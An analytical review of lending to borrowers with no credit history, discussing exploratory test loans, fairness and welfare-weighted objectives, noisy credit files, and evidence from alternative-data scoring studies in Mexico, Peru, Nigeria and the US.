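Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, propose using the model's margin of error in lending decisions. A model trained on few first-time borrowers has a wider margin for them. In one version, the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment plus the margin exceeds the cut-off. The invented lender would then approve a first-time applicant at 76% plus or minus 7 points and reject an applicant with a credit file at 76% plus or minus 2. This advantage shrinks as repayment data come in, and Lee and colleagues distinguish it from affirmative action because it depends on uncertainty rather than group membership.

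One study simulated 20,000 loan applicants over successive quarters, using data with various kinds of bias against one group. It compared a plain logistic regression with three versions that reserved a small share of decisions for exploration. One version chose applicants at random from an uncertain middle range, another favoured those with the best predicted chances, and the third chose at random among people whose predictions had a margin of error that included the cut-off.

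Favouring the best predicted chances earned the most under nearly every kind of bias. That method and the one based on margins of error also tended to have smaller gaps in approval rates than the plain model, though no method was fairest under every kind of bias. The simulation is a poor guide to first-time borrowers because it began with a quarter in which the lender knew every applicant's outcome, which would already give a lender most of what it needs.

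Lee and colleagues also tried training on the estimated results of rejecting people. They count refusing someone who would default as a gain of g, and refusing someone who would repay as a loss of l. When these terms are added to ordinary profit, the method favors approving anyone whose chance of repayment is above 50%, whatever g and l are. The invented lender would lose 12.50 on average on an applicant at 55%. In the simulations, a fixed budget set the cut-off, which limits such losses, but this method was consistently the least profitable across the kinds of bias tested.

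### Starting with a smaller loan

A lender can also make its test loans smaller. Yang and colleagues point out that this costs less but gives noisier evidence, since some people who repay a small loan would default on a large one.

Suppose the invented lender tests 60 people with loans a quarter of the usual size, each of which gains 2.50 if repaid and loses 10 if not. Half of the people who would default on a full loan repay the small one, so the test loans default at 6% or 15%, where full loans would have defaulted at 12% or 30%. The lender's best rule is to continue lending after five or fewer defaults. It now stops wrongly 15% of the time and continues wrongly 10% of the time, but the test is still worth about 510, almost as much as with full loans. Small loans make the biggest difference in the bad case, where the lender loses about 110 on average instead of 340, and about 9 people default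 on a small loan instead of 18 on a large one. The example ignores processing costs, which are higher relative to the size of a small loan.

Lenders often promise a larger loan to borrowers who repay the first. J-PAL's *Reducing the cost of lending to low-income borrowers* reviews nine randomised trials of credit scoring, social pressure and incentives of this kind, and concludes that they can encourage repayment and reduce default. But the promise also makes it harder for a lender to learn from the small loan how people will repay the last large one, because by then they no longer have a bigger loan to look forward to.

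A cheap first loan does not always give a borrower a usable credit record. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (Zinman, Karlan and colleagues, 2019) studied credit-builder loans, in which the lender typically holds the money until the borrower has paid the instalments. On average, the loans had no effect on whether people had a credit score.

### Borrowers who default so that others can borrow

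The most serious objection to exploration is that it can harm borrowers, while the benefits go to the lender and later applicants. The test of 60 full-size loans leads to about 7 defaults in the good case and 18 in the bad one. Borrowers who default may face debt collectors, and the default may be the first entry in their credit file, which makes the next loan harder to get. At First Macro, the applicants didn't know they were part of an experiment, and the typical loan was 37% of a borrower's net monthly income.

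A defender can reply that every lender learns from its defaulters, and that these applicants asked for the loan. Rejecting the whole group also does harm, since between 70% and 88% of them would have repaid. This reply is only partly convincing, because borrowers in a test don't know that the lender's own model put them below the cut-off. In ordinary lending, the lender expects the borrower to be a good risk.

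Lenders can reduce the harm, however, by making smaller loans. They can also lend in batches and stop at the twelfth default, since by then they already know they won't continue. In the bad case, they would stop after about 40 loans, provided the loans are short enough for results to arrive in time. Lenders could forgive test loans that go bad, but they can't announce this in advance because the promise would change who repays.

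### Whether a lottery is fair

A lottery can give different answers to two people with identical applications. Lee and colleagues warn that this could breach anti-discrimination law in some circumstances. They also cite research in which people's views of a random procedure depended partly on how familiar it was. Kilbertus and colleagues concede that "not all exploring policies may be (equally) acceptable to society".

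They suggest approving everyone who passes the current model's cut-off and holding the lottery only among the rest. Nobody is then worse off than under the cut-off alone, unless the lender has a fixed budget and the test loans displace others. First Macro's lottery was harsher because it refused some applicants with fairly good scores. Karlan and Zinman caution against refusing clearly creditworthy people, since a refusal might discourage them from applying elsewhere.

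An ordinary cut-off is also more arbitrary than it looks. It can approve a first-time applicant scored at 80% and reject one scored at 79%, although the model's margin of error for both may be several points wide. A lottery would give both applicants a chance of getting a loan.

### Small lenders and competitors

The invented lender makes 2,350 on its 490 existing loans. Its 60 test loans would reduce that by about 1% on average, but by 13% if the default rate is 30%. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, offer a way to limit the damage by capping the share of all approved loans that default. If n existing loans default at rate d and the cap is α, the lender can make

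(α − d) × n / (1 − α)

test loans and stay within the cap even if every one of them defaults. With 51 defaults in 490 loans and a cap of 20%, that allows 58 test loans. Because 20% is also the break-even rate, the lender couldn't lose money overall even in the worst case.

Exploration can do little harm when each mistake is minor. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, found that making 8% of decisions at random lowered the collector's expected score by about 0.5%. A badly chosen loan usually costs much more than a badly chosen attempt to collect a debt.

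A cap does little for a very small lender, because its problem is a small sample. A lender a tenth the size, with 36 rejected first-time applicants, could test six of them and would gain about 16 on average, less than a third as much per applicant as the larger lender. Lee and colleagues also note that in Kilbertus and colleagues' experiments, the exploring rules did not overtake a fixed cut-off until the 50th update, which would take more than 12 years for a lender that retrained every quarter. Small lenders could pool their tests, or a development bank could cover the losses.

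Competitors can also profit from a test they did not pay for. If the lender reports repayments to a credit bureau, rivals can offer the successful borrowers cheaper loans, leaving the lender with the defaults. This is good for the borrowers, but it may discourage lenders from testing anyone, especially in groups that look less promising beforehand. When 12% and 30% are equally likely and the test is always right, the 60 loans cost 30 on average and the later loans bring in 600, so the lender breaks even if it keeps 5% of the later business. If the chance of the 12% rate is only one in five, the test costs 192 and the later loans bring in 240, so the lender has to keep 80%. Competition is therefore most likely to deter tests of groups that lenders already consider bad risks, and public money would make the most difference for those tests.

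## The case for counting the borrower's benefit

All the objectives so far judge a loan by whether the borrower repays it. Many development economists see repayment as the lender's outcome and want lenders to measure the borrower's welfare too. CGAP, a partnership that works on financial services for poor people, takes this view in a 2026 review of 405 studies of credit. It advises lenders to ask both whether an applicant would repay and whether the applicant has a use for the money that would earn more than the loan costs.

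### Where repayment and welfare part

A borrower can repay by giving up something that matters more than the loan. Human Rights Watch's *Debt Traps* (2025) draws on interviews with 56 Indigenous residents and community leaders in Cambodia, 52 of whom had microfinance loans. Borrowers described eating less, selling land and taking their children out of school to keep up payments. Some borrowed from moneylenders to repay their microfinance loans, which helped the microfinance companies meet their performance targets. A repayment record wouldn't reveal any of this, so a model trained on those repayments would score similar people as good risks. The interviews can't establish how common such cases are.

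A default can also look worse than it is. Suppose a shopkeeper borrows 100 to replace a broken freezer, pays back 95 and then stops. The lender loses 5 and records a default, but the shop stays open. A model trained to predict default treats this loan the same as one on which the borrower paid nothing.

Bryan, Karlan and Osman (2024), in *Big Loans to Small Businesses*, tested whether a lender's usual judgement identifies the borrowers who gain. An Egyptian lender offered some existing clients loans four times as large as their last one, and others loans twice as large. The bigger loans made little difference on average, but they raised profits by 55% among the quarter of businesses that the researchers' model expected to gain most and cut them by 52% among the quarter it expected to gain least.

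Among these clients, none of whom was a first-time borrower, the businesses that gained most from a big loan were no more likely to default, but loan officers had thought them riskier. The officers expected a big loan to raise the chance of default by nearly 45% for these businesses, compared with 25% for those that went on to lose money. Officers received no bonus if their clients' repayment rate fell below 97%, so Bryan and colleagues think the officers would have steered big loans away from the people who could use them best.

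### What a lender can train on

Credit models are usually trained to predict 90-day delinquency. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) describes one of the most widely used public data sets for credit scoring, which records this outcome for 150,000 borrowers over two years. A lender could choose four other outcomes instead.

| Outcome | When the lender learns it | Applicants it favours |
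|---|---|---|
| 90-day delinquency | Over months or years | People who keep up payments, whatever they give up to do so |
| Profit | When the loan ends | People who borrow more or pay higher rates, and repay |
| Repayment of the first loan | Often within weeks | People who will soon have cash |
| Later access to credit | After a year or more | People whom lenders will want back |
| Borrower's welfare | After a trial and a survey | People whose lives the loan improves most |

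Profit accounts for the shopkeeper's 95, which delinquency ignores, but selecting borrowers for profit can reduce access to credit. Athey, Fava and colleagues (2026), in *Profits and Social Impacts*, used data from lenders in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia that had approved some microloans at random. Two of the three could have raised their average profit margin by 7 to 9 percentage points by using machine learning to pick the most profitable applicants, but doing so would have excluded more women and lower-income households.

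Lenders can quickly see whether a first loan is repaid, which is useful when they have little outcome data on new borrowers. *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) studies a Nigerian phone lender that typically expects repayment in 28 days and offers larger loans to people who repay. But the default rate on individual loans understates how many borrowers default, since 7% of the loans in the study ended in default while 23% of the borrowers defaulted at least once.

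Later access to credit comes closer to the borrower's interests, since a default can shut someone out for years, but it is not the same as welfare. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* reports that repayment plans restored access to credit for people who had defaulted on digital loans, but did not otherwise improve their welfare.

### Adding benefit to profit

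A lender doesn't have to choose between profit and welfare. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, give each person two scores, one for expected profit and one for the expected change in welfare, and combine them with a weight α between 0 and 1. The lender approves an applicant when

(1 − α) × expected profit + α × expected benefit ≥ 0.

Dividing by 1 − α gives a version that is easier to read:

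expected profit + λ × expected benefit ≥ 0, where λ = α / (1 − α).

The weight λ is the amount of profit the lender will give up for one unit of benefit. If b is an applicant's expected benefit, the break-even chance of repayment changes from l / (g + l) to

(l − λ × b) / (g + l).

When λ is 0.5, the hypothetical lender's cut-off falls from 80% to 70% for someone who would gain 10 from the loan, and rises to 84% for someone who would lose 4.

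Suppose the lender's 400 first-time applicants fall into four groups of 100, and the lender knows how much each group would benefit, measured in the same units as its profit.

| Group | Chance of repayment | Profit per loan | Benefit per borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees covering bills | 90% | 5 | −4 |
| Shopkeepers | 86% | 3 | 6 |
| Seasonal traders | 78% | −1 | 10 |
| People between jobs | 70% | −5 | 5 |

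Raising the weight changes whom it approves.

| Weight λ | Approved | Total profit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Employees, shopkeepers | 800 | 200 |
| 0.5 | Employees, shopkeepers, seasonal traders | 700 | 1,200 |
| 1.1 | Everyone | 200 | 1,700 |
| 2 | Everyone except employees | −300 | 2,100 |

Each of these rules is Pareto-optimal, meaning it lies on the frontier between profit and benefit. The first 100 of profit the lender gives up brings borrowers 1,000 of benefit. The next 500 brings them another 500, and the 500 after that only 400. Rolf and colleagues prove that returns always diminish along this frontier, so a lender that starts by maximizing profit can usually do the most good per unit of profit with the first small amount it gives up.

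They also prove that a limit on differences between groups is a special case of this objective. A lender that maximises profit under a demographic parity limit behaves as if a loan benefited every member of the disadvantaged group and harmed every member of the other group. The limit therefore implies a crude guess about benefit, which would be the same for a seasonal trader as for an employee in the same group who will skip meals to repay.

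Rolf and colleagues tried the method on YouTube videos and on shellfish harvesting, where they could measure both goals. *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023) applied it to 1,618 customers of a digital lender in Nigeria, some of whom the lender had approved at random. It used each person's existing credit score to predict both profit and the change in an index of depression and life satisfaction. Giving up 0.1% of profit raised average welfare by 11%, and giving up 1% raised it by about 61%. These percentages are hard to interpret because average welfare under the profit-maximising rule was below zero. The more useful finding is that predicted profit rose with the credit score, while the clear gains in welfare were mostly among people with low scores, so the lender was turning away many of the people its loans would have helped most.

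### Nobody borrows and doesn't borrow

Counting benefit makes the missing-outcome problem worse. Benefit is the difference between how a borrower fares with a loan and how they would have fared without it. The invented lender knows that 34 of its 40 first-time borrowers repaid, but it doesn't know how any of the 40 would have fared without the loan. So it has repayment outcomes for a tenth of its first-time applicants and benefit outcomes for none. Reject inference can't help, because it relies on approved loans, which have no benefit outcomes either.

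A lender can still estimate average benefit by approving some applicants at random, as it would to learn about repayment, and comparing them with the people it refused. It also has to ask both groups how they are doing, which is hard when it has no further dealings with the people it refused. In the Nigerian trial, the researchers invited all 46,937 applicants by text message to a phone survey and got 1,618 usable answers, about 3%. Björkegren and colleagues weighted the answers to adjust for uneven response, but weights can't correct for people who stayed silent because the loan had gone badly.

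The samples also have to be large. Under the usual statistical standards, detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations, about the size of the gain in well-being in the Nigerian trial, takes roughly 400 people, half of them approved. The invented lender has that many first-time applicants in a year. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes more than 3,000 people. A score has to show which borrowers benefit more, and detecting a difference between two halves of the sample takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

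Even a perfect trial can leave unknown how many borrowers a loan helped and how many it harmed. Suppose 70 of 100 shops that got a loan are open a year later, as are 70 of 100 that didn't. The loans may have changed nothing, or they may have saved 30 shops and closed 30 others. Facts about the owners can narrow the possibilities. Suppose half the owners are experienced, and their shops' survival rate is 90% with a loan and 50% without, while the rates for the other half are the reverse. Then the loans must have saved at least 20 shops in every 100 and closed at least 20. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (Fava, 2024) generalises this reasoning and uses machine learning to find the most informative facts. In five microloan trials with average effects close to zero, it showed that some households were better off without the loan.

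The facts a lender usually collects may not be enough to show who would benefit from a loan. In a study in Egypt, researchers found no significant differences in who gained from a bigger loan when they used only business records and demographics. They found differences after adding psychological and cognitive tests, but applicants might learn to game those tests if a loan depended on the answers. Athey and colleagues tried to estimate how choosing the most profitable applicants would affect borrowers' incomes, but their estimate was too imprecise to show whether incomes would rise or fall.

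Cheaper measures can fill some of the gap. CGAP recommends tracking how much of a borrower's income goes on repayments, how often they roll loans over and how their loans grow. *Does digital credit lead to over-indebtedness*, from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, puts repayments at 15% of monthly household income in India and 34% in Kenya and Ghana. Growth in loan size is a less reliable measure. One Cambodian couple in the Human Rights Watch interviews quickly repaid two small loans, then took larger and larger ones, which would have looked like progress until their crops failed.

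### Refusing people for their own good

The combined objective can lead a lender to refuse someone who would repay. In the example, the employees lose their loans once λ passes 1.25, because the model predicts that borrowing will hurt them. Many people would call this paternalism, because the applicants are adults who know their own circumstances and the lender would be overruling them on the basis of a weak prediction.

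Evidence from Nigerian borrowers gives the objection some support. About 94% of those surveyed said they did not regret taking a loan. They also overestimated how often they would borrow again, whereas US payday borrowers tend to underestimate how much they will borrow.

But people don't always choose what serves them best. A review of digital credit by Robinson, Park and Blumenstock (2022) found that customers often don't understand the terms of their loans. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) compared an ordinary pawn loan with one that had structured payments. Only 11% of borrowers chose the structured loan, although at least 28% would have paid less with it. Hardly any of those who turned it down would have paid more with it. This is strong evidence that many borrowers don't minimise their costs, but it is weaker evidence that they chose badly, since some may have been willing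 to pay for flexibility.

A lender can avoid most of the problem by counting benefit only when it is positive. It would then approve everyone a profit-maximising lender would, plus some others, and would not refuse anyone on the grounds that the loan would hurt them. In the example, this caps total benefit at 1,700 instead of 2,100, and the employees still get loans that hurt them. The lender could warn them, but a warning may not deter them. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Malawi in which telling borrowers more about high fees and the risks of default increased demand.

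### Choosing the measure and the weight

Another objection is that welfare is too vague to optimise. The Nigerian loans improved well-being but had no clear effect on income, so a score trained on income might favour quite different people from one trained on well-being. Three months is also a short time, and CGAP warns that harm from repeated borrowing for everyday needs builds up gradually. Surveys without a comparison group are easier to run but harder to interpret. For *Microfinance Index 2025*, Baqueiro Fuentes, Sukumar and colleagues (2025) asked 24,450 clients of 85 lenders whether they had ever cut back on food to make repayments. They acknowledge that people tend to give positive answers, and that without a control group they can't be sure what the loans caused.

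Defenders can reply that leaving welfare out gives it a weight of zero, which is also a judgement, and one that people seldom argue for. Bad measurement is still a reason for caution. When Rolf and colleagues trained their shellfish scores on only 16 examples, giving welfare any weight reduced welfare.

A lender that can't tell which borrowers benefit more can still use the average benefit, which takes only an ordinary trial to estimate. In the example, the average is 4.25 per borrower, so with λ at 0.5 the cut-off falls to about 76% for everyone, which is low enough to admit the seasonal traders.

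The weight on the borrower's benefit is harder to settle because the lender pays for it. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) leaves the decision to a simulated regulator, which learns by trial and error how to steer five competing lenders with taxes. The regulator did better than simpler tax rules and no intervention, but a real one can't experiment so freely, and someone would still have to decide how much access is worth.

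Even a lender that wants to do good may fail to get its staff to pursue that aim. Karlan, Osman and Zinman studied loan officers who received a tool for identifying poorer clients. The officers did not bring in more poor applicants, and their loans defaulted more often. The researchers suggest including social outcomes in staff evaluations or keeping such efforts separate from the core business.

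A government or donor could instead leave the lender's weight at zero and pay for the loans it wants. The invented lender loses 1 on average on each loan to a seasonal trader, who gains 10. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 per loan would make it profitable to approve all 100 traders, at a total cost of a little over 100.

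## Whether repayment can be predicted for people with no credit history

The choice among the five objectives depends partly on how well a lender can predict which first-time borrowers will repay. If alternative data can separate good risks from bad ones, a lender that aims only for accuracy will lend to many people it now refuses. If most defaults among these borrowers come from events nobody could have foreseen, better prediction will change little, and the lender will have to accept more losses or change the loan itself to reach more of them.

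### Why predictions fail

A model can predict badly for first-time borrowers because the lender has seen too few of them repay or default. The invented lender has seen 40. If bank-account data would sort its first-time applicants into one half with a 90% chance of repaying and another with a 53% chance, as in the earlier example, and the 40 loans split evenly, the lender would expect 2 defaults in one half and about 9 in the other. That is enough to notice one strong pattern, but 40 loans are far too few to work out how fifty facts about each person combine. Test loans or records pooled with other lenders would solve this problem, and giving the existing loans more weight would help a little.

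The data can also be noisy, meaning the recorded facts only roughly indicate each person's risk. Suppose the lender made 4,000 loans to first-time borrowers with similar application forms, and 15% defaulted. It would know the group's default rate to within about one percentage point, but it would still have to give every new applicant with a similar form the same score. More loans of the same kind wouldn't help it distinguish between these applicants, so it would need new facts about each person.

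Even with perfect data, whether someone repays depends partly on chance. In the bank-account example, 94 of the 114 people who would default are in the riskier half, along with 106 of the 286 who would repay. A model that knew everyone's exact chance of repayment would have an AUC of only 0.73, because it could not tell which people within each half would default. So an AUC in the 0.70s can come from a poor model or from one that is close to the best possible. Either model can still be useful, since the same data let the lender approve 200 more people and earn 1,000. If chance is the main obstacle, a lender can do more by changing the loan than by improving the model, for example with smaller instalments or insurance against losing a job.

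### Noisier records for minority and low-income applicants

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tried to separate the effect of having too few repayment outcomes from the effect of having too little information about applicants. They used credit records from 2009 to 2017 for US mortgage applicants, drawn from a panel of 50 million people. They could also follow rejected applicants, because most had other debts. An applicant counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying.

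VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted these defaults less accurately for minority applicants (its AUC was 7% lower than for others) and for the quarter with the lowest incomes (9% lower than for everyone else).

Blattner and Nelson then trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. If the problem was that most of the training data came from other groups, giving each group equal weight or its own model should have narrowed the gap. Neither change did so noticeably, whether they used logistic regression or more complex methods. But their training data included about 84,000 minority applicants, which gave them plenty of outcomes to learn from. A lender with only 40 outcomes may have both problems, so the result doesn't rule out that weighting would help it.

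The contents of the credit files mattered much more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Files with a past default or without a mortgage were also less informative. When Blattner and Nelson grouped applicants by nine types of file, differences in the mix of types explained 46% to 53% of the accuracy gap.

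Most of the remaining gap was among people with no default on record, so it was a gap in predicting first defaults, which include every default by a first-time borrower. Adding payday loan records, which ordinary credit bureaus often lack, did not narrow the gap. Blattner and Nelson suggest that some groups' incomes are more exposed to shocks, which would make their first defaults harder for any lender to predict.

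Noise lowers approvals because a sensible lender gives less weight to an unreliable score and more to the average for the applicant's group. In Blattner and Nelson's model, with risks measured in log odds, the lender's estimate is

(h × s + k × m) / (h + k),

where s is the risk that the score indicates and m is the group average. The weight h is one divided by the variance of the noise in the score, and k is one divided by the variance of true risk within the group. Take an applicant whose score indicates a 90% chance of repayment, in a group where the average is 71.5%. If h equals k, the estimate is 83%, and the invented lender approves. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for others. With that much noise the estimate falls to 76%, and the lender rejects the same person. To get a loan, the applicant would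 now need a score indicating 97%, compared with 86% before.

They also simulated the mortgage market with equally precise credit scores for everyone, leaving differences in actual risk unchanged. This cut the gap in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people whom lenders had rejected even though lending to them made economic sense. The simulation estimates the benefit of better information but doesn't identify a source for it, and a lender can't add information to a thin credit file by changing its model's training objective.

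More than 90% of the applicants already had a loan of some kind, so the study mostly describes people with slightly more credit experience than first-time borrowers. First-time borrowers have no credit accounts, so information useful for predicting whether they will repay has to come from outside the credit file.

### Delivery orders in Mexico

Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024), in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, tested whether repayment could be predicted for applicants to RappiCard Mexico, a joint venture between a bank and the delivery platform Rappi that issues credit cards through Rappi's app. They had data on 686,277 applicants with no credit bureau score. None had held a credit card before, although some had a short record of another kind of loan.

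Researchers trained a model to predict who would fall more than 60 days behind on repayment, using each person's delivery orders, facts such as phone model and email provider, a score based on phone records, and statistics about the neighbourhood. Its AUC was 0.752 overall and rose with the number of orders a person had made, from 0.707 for people with two orders or fewer to 0.777 for those with at least 27. An order history therefore works somewhat like a credit file, and predictions are less accurate for people with a short one.

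The group of facts that included phone model and email provider was more useful than the orders. Leaving it out lowered the AUC by 0.044, while leaving out the orders lowered it by 0.028. Neighbourhood statistics added almost nothing. The reductions for all the sources add up to 0.10, far less than the model's 0.25 advantage over guessing, because the sources contain overlapping information.

An AUC of 0.752 is high for this kind of applicant. Chioda and colleagues cite Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2023), who studied an Indian lender and found an AUC of 0.674 for people without a credit history and 0.738 for those with one. But Björkegren and Grissen (2020), who studied phone airtime credit in South America, found similar AUCs for the two groups, 0.719 and 0.708.

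RappiCard approved about one applicant in five, using simple rules, and the researchers have repayment data only for those people. They also excluded anyone who never used the card or had used it for less than 120 days. Nobody knows how well the model would rank the other four fifths of applicants. At Monedo, the online lender discussed earlier, testing on accepted loans alone typically misstated the AUC by 0.123. An error of that size here would put the true figure anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. Chioda and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that the lender plans to give cards to a random sample of people whom the new model rejects. That test would give much better evidence than any AUC so far.

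#### Separate models for men and women

The researchers also trained separate models for women and men and compared them with a pooled model that included gender as an input. As in Blattner and Nelson's test, accuracy hardly changed, with the AUC falling from 0.752 to 0.750. But with a 20% limit on predicted default, the separate models approved 12.3% of the women the pooled model rejected and rejected 4.0% of the women it approved. The share of women approved rose from about 54% to 58%, while the share of men stayed near 55%. Mexican law allows lenders to use separate models for women and men.

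Chioda and colleagues describe the newly approved women as low-risk and the cost as negligible, because the default rate among approved borrowers rose only from 9.8% to 10.2%. That seems too generous. The published shares imply that, in a test group of about 24,600 people, the separate models approved about 300 more people than the pooled model, including about 80 more defaulters. This net addition had a default rate of more than one in four, above the lender's own 20% limit. The separate model for women also ranked their risk slightly less well than the pooled one (0.740 against 0.744). Approving more women may still be worth the cost, but the figures don't show that the pooled model had overlooked a group of safe borrowers.

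A later version by Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues (2026) is forthcoming under the same title in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. Its abstract leaves out the comparison of men and women and instead reports that a model trained to predict profit earned about as much as one trained to predict default.

### Psychometric tests and bank statements

A lender can also ask applicants for new information. In 2012 a large bank in Peru began giving small-business owners a 45-minute test of personality, intelligence and honesty, built by a company called the Entrepreneurial Finance Lab. The bank offered a loan to anyone who scored above a threshold, and could still approve the rest by its usual method.

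Arráiz, Bruhn and colleagues (2018), in *Are Psychometric Tools a Viable Screening Method*, compared applicants just above a bank's threshold for passing a psychometric test with those just below it. The bank had picked the threshold arbitrarily, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar. Among applicants without a credit history, about 10% of those just below took out a business loan within six months. Passing the test raised that share by 54 percentage points in the headline estimate and by up to 59 in the full results. Most of the extra loans came from other lenders, because applicants used the approval letter from the bank, which had paid for the test, to get better terms elsewhere.

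The researchers found no strong evidence that these borrowers repaid badly. They looked up every applicant's credit bureau score up to four years later, including those of people the bank refused. But the bureau bases its score largely on demographic facts when a person has never borrowed, so for applicants without a credit history, the comparison is partly between repayment records and demographic guesses. Among applicants with a credit history, passing the test led to worse scores later. Some of these people had bad records that the bank ignored because they had passed, and a guarantee against losses may have made the bank less careful about collecting.

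The study gives good evidence that a test can help people without a credit file get loans, but little evidence about how well the test ranks them, since it compares people with nearly identical scores. The company had checked the ranking on 255 small firms that had borrowed from a public bank in Argentina. Firms that failed the test were up to four times as likely to have defaulted as firms that passed. This check, too, covered only firms that had received a loan. The version of the test used in Peru was built on 920 repayment records, almost all from Africa, so too few outcomes, as well as noise, may have made it less accurate.

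Bank statements are more conventional and easier to check. *Modernizing Access to Credit for Younger Entrepreneurs* (Hair, Howell and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1.1 million US small-business loan applications made through three financial technology companies between 2013 and 2024. One company sent each application to several of its 111 lenders, so the researchers could compare how different lenders treated the same applicant. Relative to older applicants, owners under 40 were 2.4 percentage points more likely to be approved by lenders that used cash flow than by lenders that relied mainly on credit scores. The average approval rate was about 20%.

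Hair and colleagues also trained two models to predict default, one based mainly on the owner's credit score and another that added bank-account data such as deposits, balances and overdrafts. The second model was more accurate, especially for younger owners. The researchers then compared the tenth of borrowers whose predicted risk fell most when the model included bank data with the tenth whose predicted risk rose most. The share of owners under 35 was 37% higher in the first group. Among borrowers with credit scores below 740, the share of owners under 40 was about twice as high in the first group.

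Younger owners gained because their credit scores were low, not because they had better cash flow than older owners with similar scores. This fits Blattner and Nelson's account, in which a short history makes a score unreliable and other information can make up for it. But repayment was known only for borrowers whom two of the companies had funded, and the models also used each owner's credit score. The study therefore shows that cash flow helps predict repayment when added to a weak credit file, but not how well it predicts repayment alone, which a lender to first-time borrowers needs to know. Some of the data came from a project by FinRegLab, a US non-profit that researches financial technology. In September 2025 the researchers said a separate report on that project was still to come.

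### Predicting bank accounts instead of repayment

Where repayment data are missing, researchers often use a substitute. Blattner and Nelson used defaults on car loans and credit cards in place of mortgage defaults, and checked that the two were correlated among approved applicants. Hair and colleagues lacked repayment data for most of the lenders they studied, so they checked whether the businesses survived, although a business can survive and still default.

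*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) uses surveys of 23,524 adults in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The surveys did not record whether anyone had repaid a loan. The model instead predicts who has an account at a formal financial institution, as 14% of the respondents did.

The model that predicted account ownership had an AUC of 0.869, much higher than the AUC for the Mexican delivery data, but this doesn't measure how well it predicts repayment. Suppose two villages have 100 adults each, and 85 in each would repay a loan. One has a bank branch and 30 account holders, and the other has no branch and 5 account holders. A model trained to predict account ownership will correctly give lower scores to people in the second village. A lender that used those scores to choose borrowers would refuse people because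 they live far from a branch. Account ownership, the substitute label, records which people banks already serve, so a model that predicts it well will repeat the exclusion that the lender wants to end.

Kanziga and colleagues recognise much of this. They say that having an account depends on branches, agents and identity checks, and that their results describe who gains initial access to formal finance, not who defaults. They chose the surveys because they record gender, education and location, and they found no public African data set that combines these with loan defaults. Their subject is how many of the model's decisions a regulator could explain, and they found that rural and less educated people more often got scores from the part of the model that is hardest to explain.

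Substituting bank account ownership for repayment still causes a problem when interpreting the results. The study reports that in both its East African data and a Taiwanese data set of real defaults, predictions were easiest to explain for the group with the highest rate of the predicted outcome. A lender would want to lend to that group in East Africa, where it was the most likely to have a bank account, but avoid it in Taiwan, where it was the most likely to default. The study's "thin-file" group isn't defined by credit files either. It is the quarter of respondents who scored lowest on an index of education, phone access and formal employment.

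### A Mexican card for new borrowers

The largest repayment dataset on new borrowers comes from a credit card that a Mexican bank offered to people with little or no credit history. By 2010, the card accounted for about 15% of all first-time formal loans in Mexico. In *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025) followed 144,000 cardholders from March 2007 to May 2009. Over those 26 months, 19% of the cardholders defaulted. The rate was 36% among those who had been with the bank for less than a year.

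An early draft, *Expanding Financial Access Via Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2018), concluded that default was hard to predict from what the bank knew when it issued the card. The best model had an AUC of 0.79, higher than the 0.752 that Chioda and colleagues call effective, so the two studies disagree less about the facts than their wording suggests. Castellanos and colleagues compared their result for Mexican cards with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.95 for US credit cards, where lenders have years of records. Chioda and colleagues compared their delivery-app result with results for people who are hard to score.

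| People scored | Event predicted | Outcomes known for | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgage applicants with one or two accounts | 90 days behind on another loan | Approved and rejected applicants | 0.72 |
| Mexican app users with no credit score | 60 days behind on the card | Approved applicants who used the card | 0.75 |
| Mexican holders of the card for new borrowers | Three payments in a row below the minimum | Cardholders who had kept up for six months | 0.79 |
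| Adults in four East African countries | Having a bank account | Everyone surveyed | 0.87 |

Two details in the early draft support the pessimistic reading. A simple linear regression did as well as the best machine-learning method, which suggests that the information, not the model, limited the predictions. When the researchers added each person's card purchases, payments and balance for March 2007, the AUC rose only to 0.81.

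The sample could explain part of that. The bank studied only cardholders who had made at least the minimum payment in each of the previous six months, which excluded people who missed payments early on and might have been the easiest to predict. The sample also makes it hard to say anything about first-time borrowers alone, because only 47% had no other formal loan when they applied, and the model could use earlier loans and missed payments for the rest. Its accuracy for people with no record was probably lower than 0.79, but the draft doesn't report it separately. As with the delivery app, nothing is known about the applicants the bank turned down.

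In the 2025 version, Castellanos and colleagues find that losing a job is one cause of default. They matched cardholders to social security records and studied workers who lost their jobs when their employer made large cuts, since those workers had probably not caused their own dismissal. Losing a job raised the chance of default by 7.6 percentage points over the next 18 months. Job loss affected 43% of the cardholders with formal jobs, and the newest cardholders were 1.34 times as likely to experience it as those who had held the card for more than two years.

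Changing the interest rate had a much smaller effect. The bank had assigned rates randomly, and cutting the rate from 45% to 15% lowered default by only 2.5 percentage points. Central bank officials had expected a drop of 8.6 points. Among the newest borrowers, the cut had no effect.

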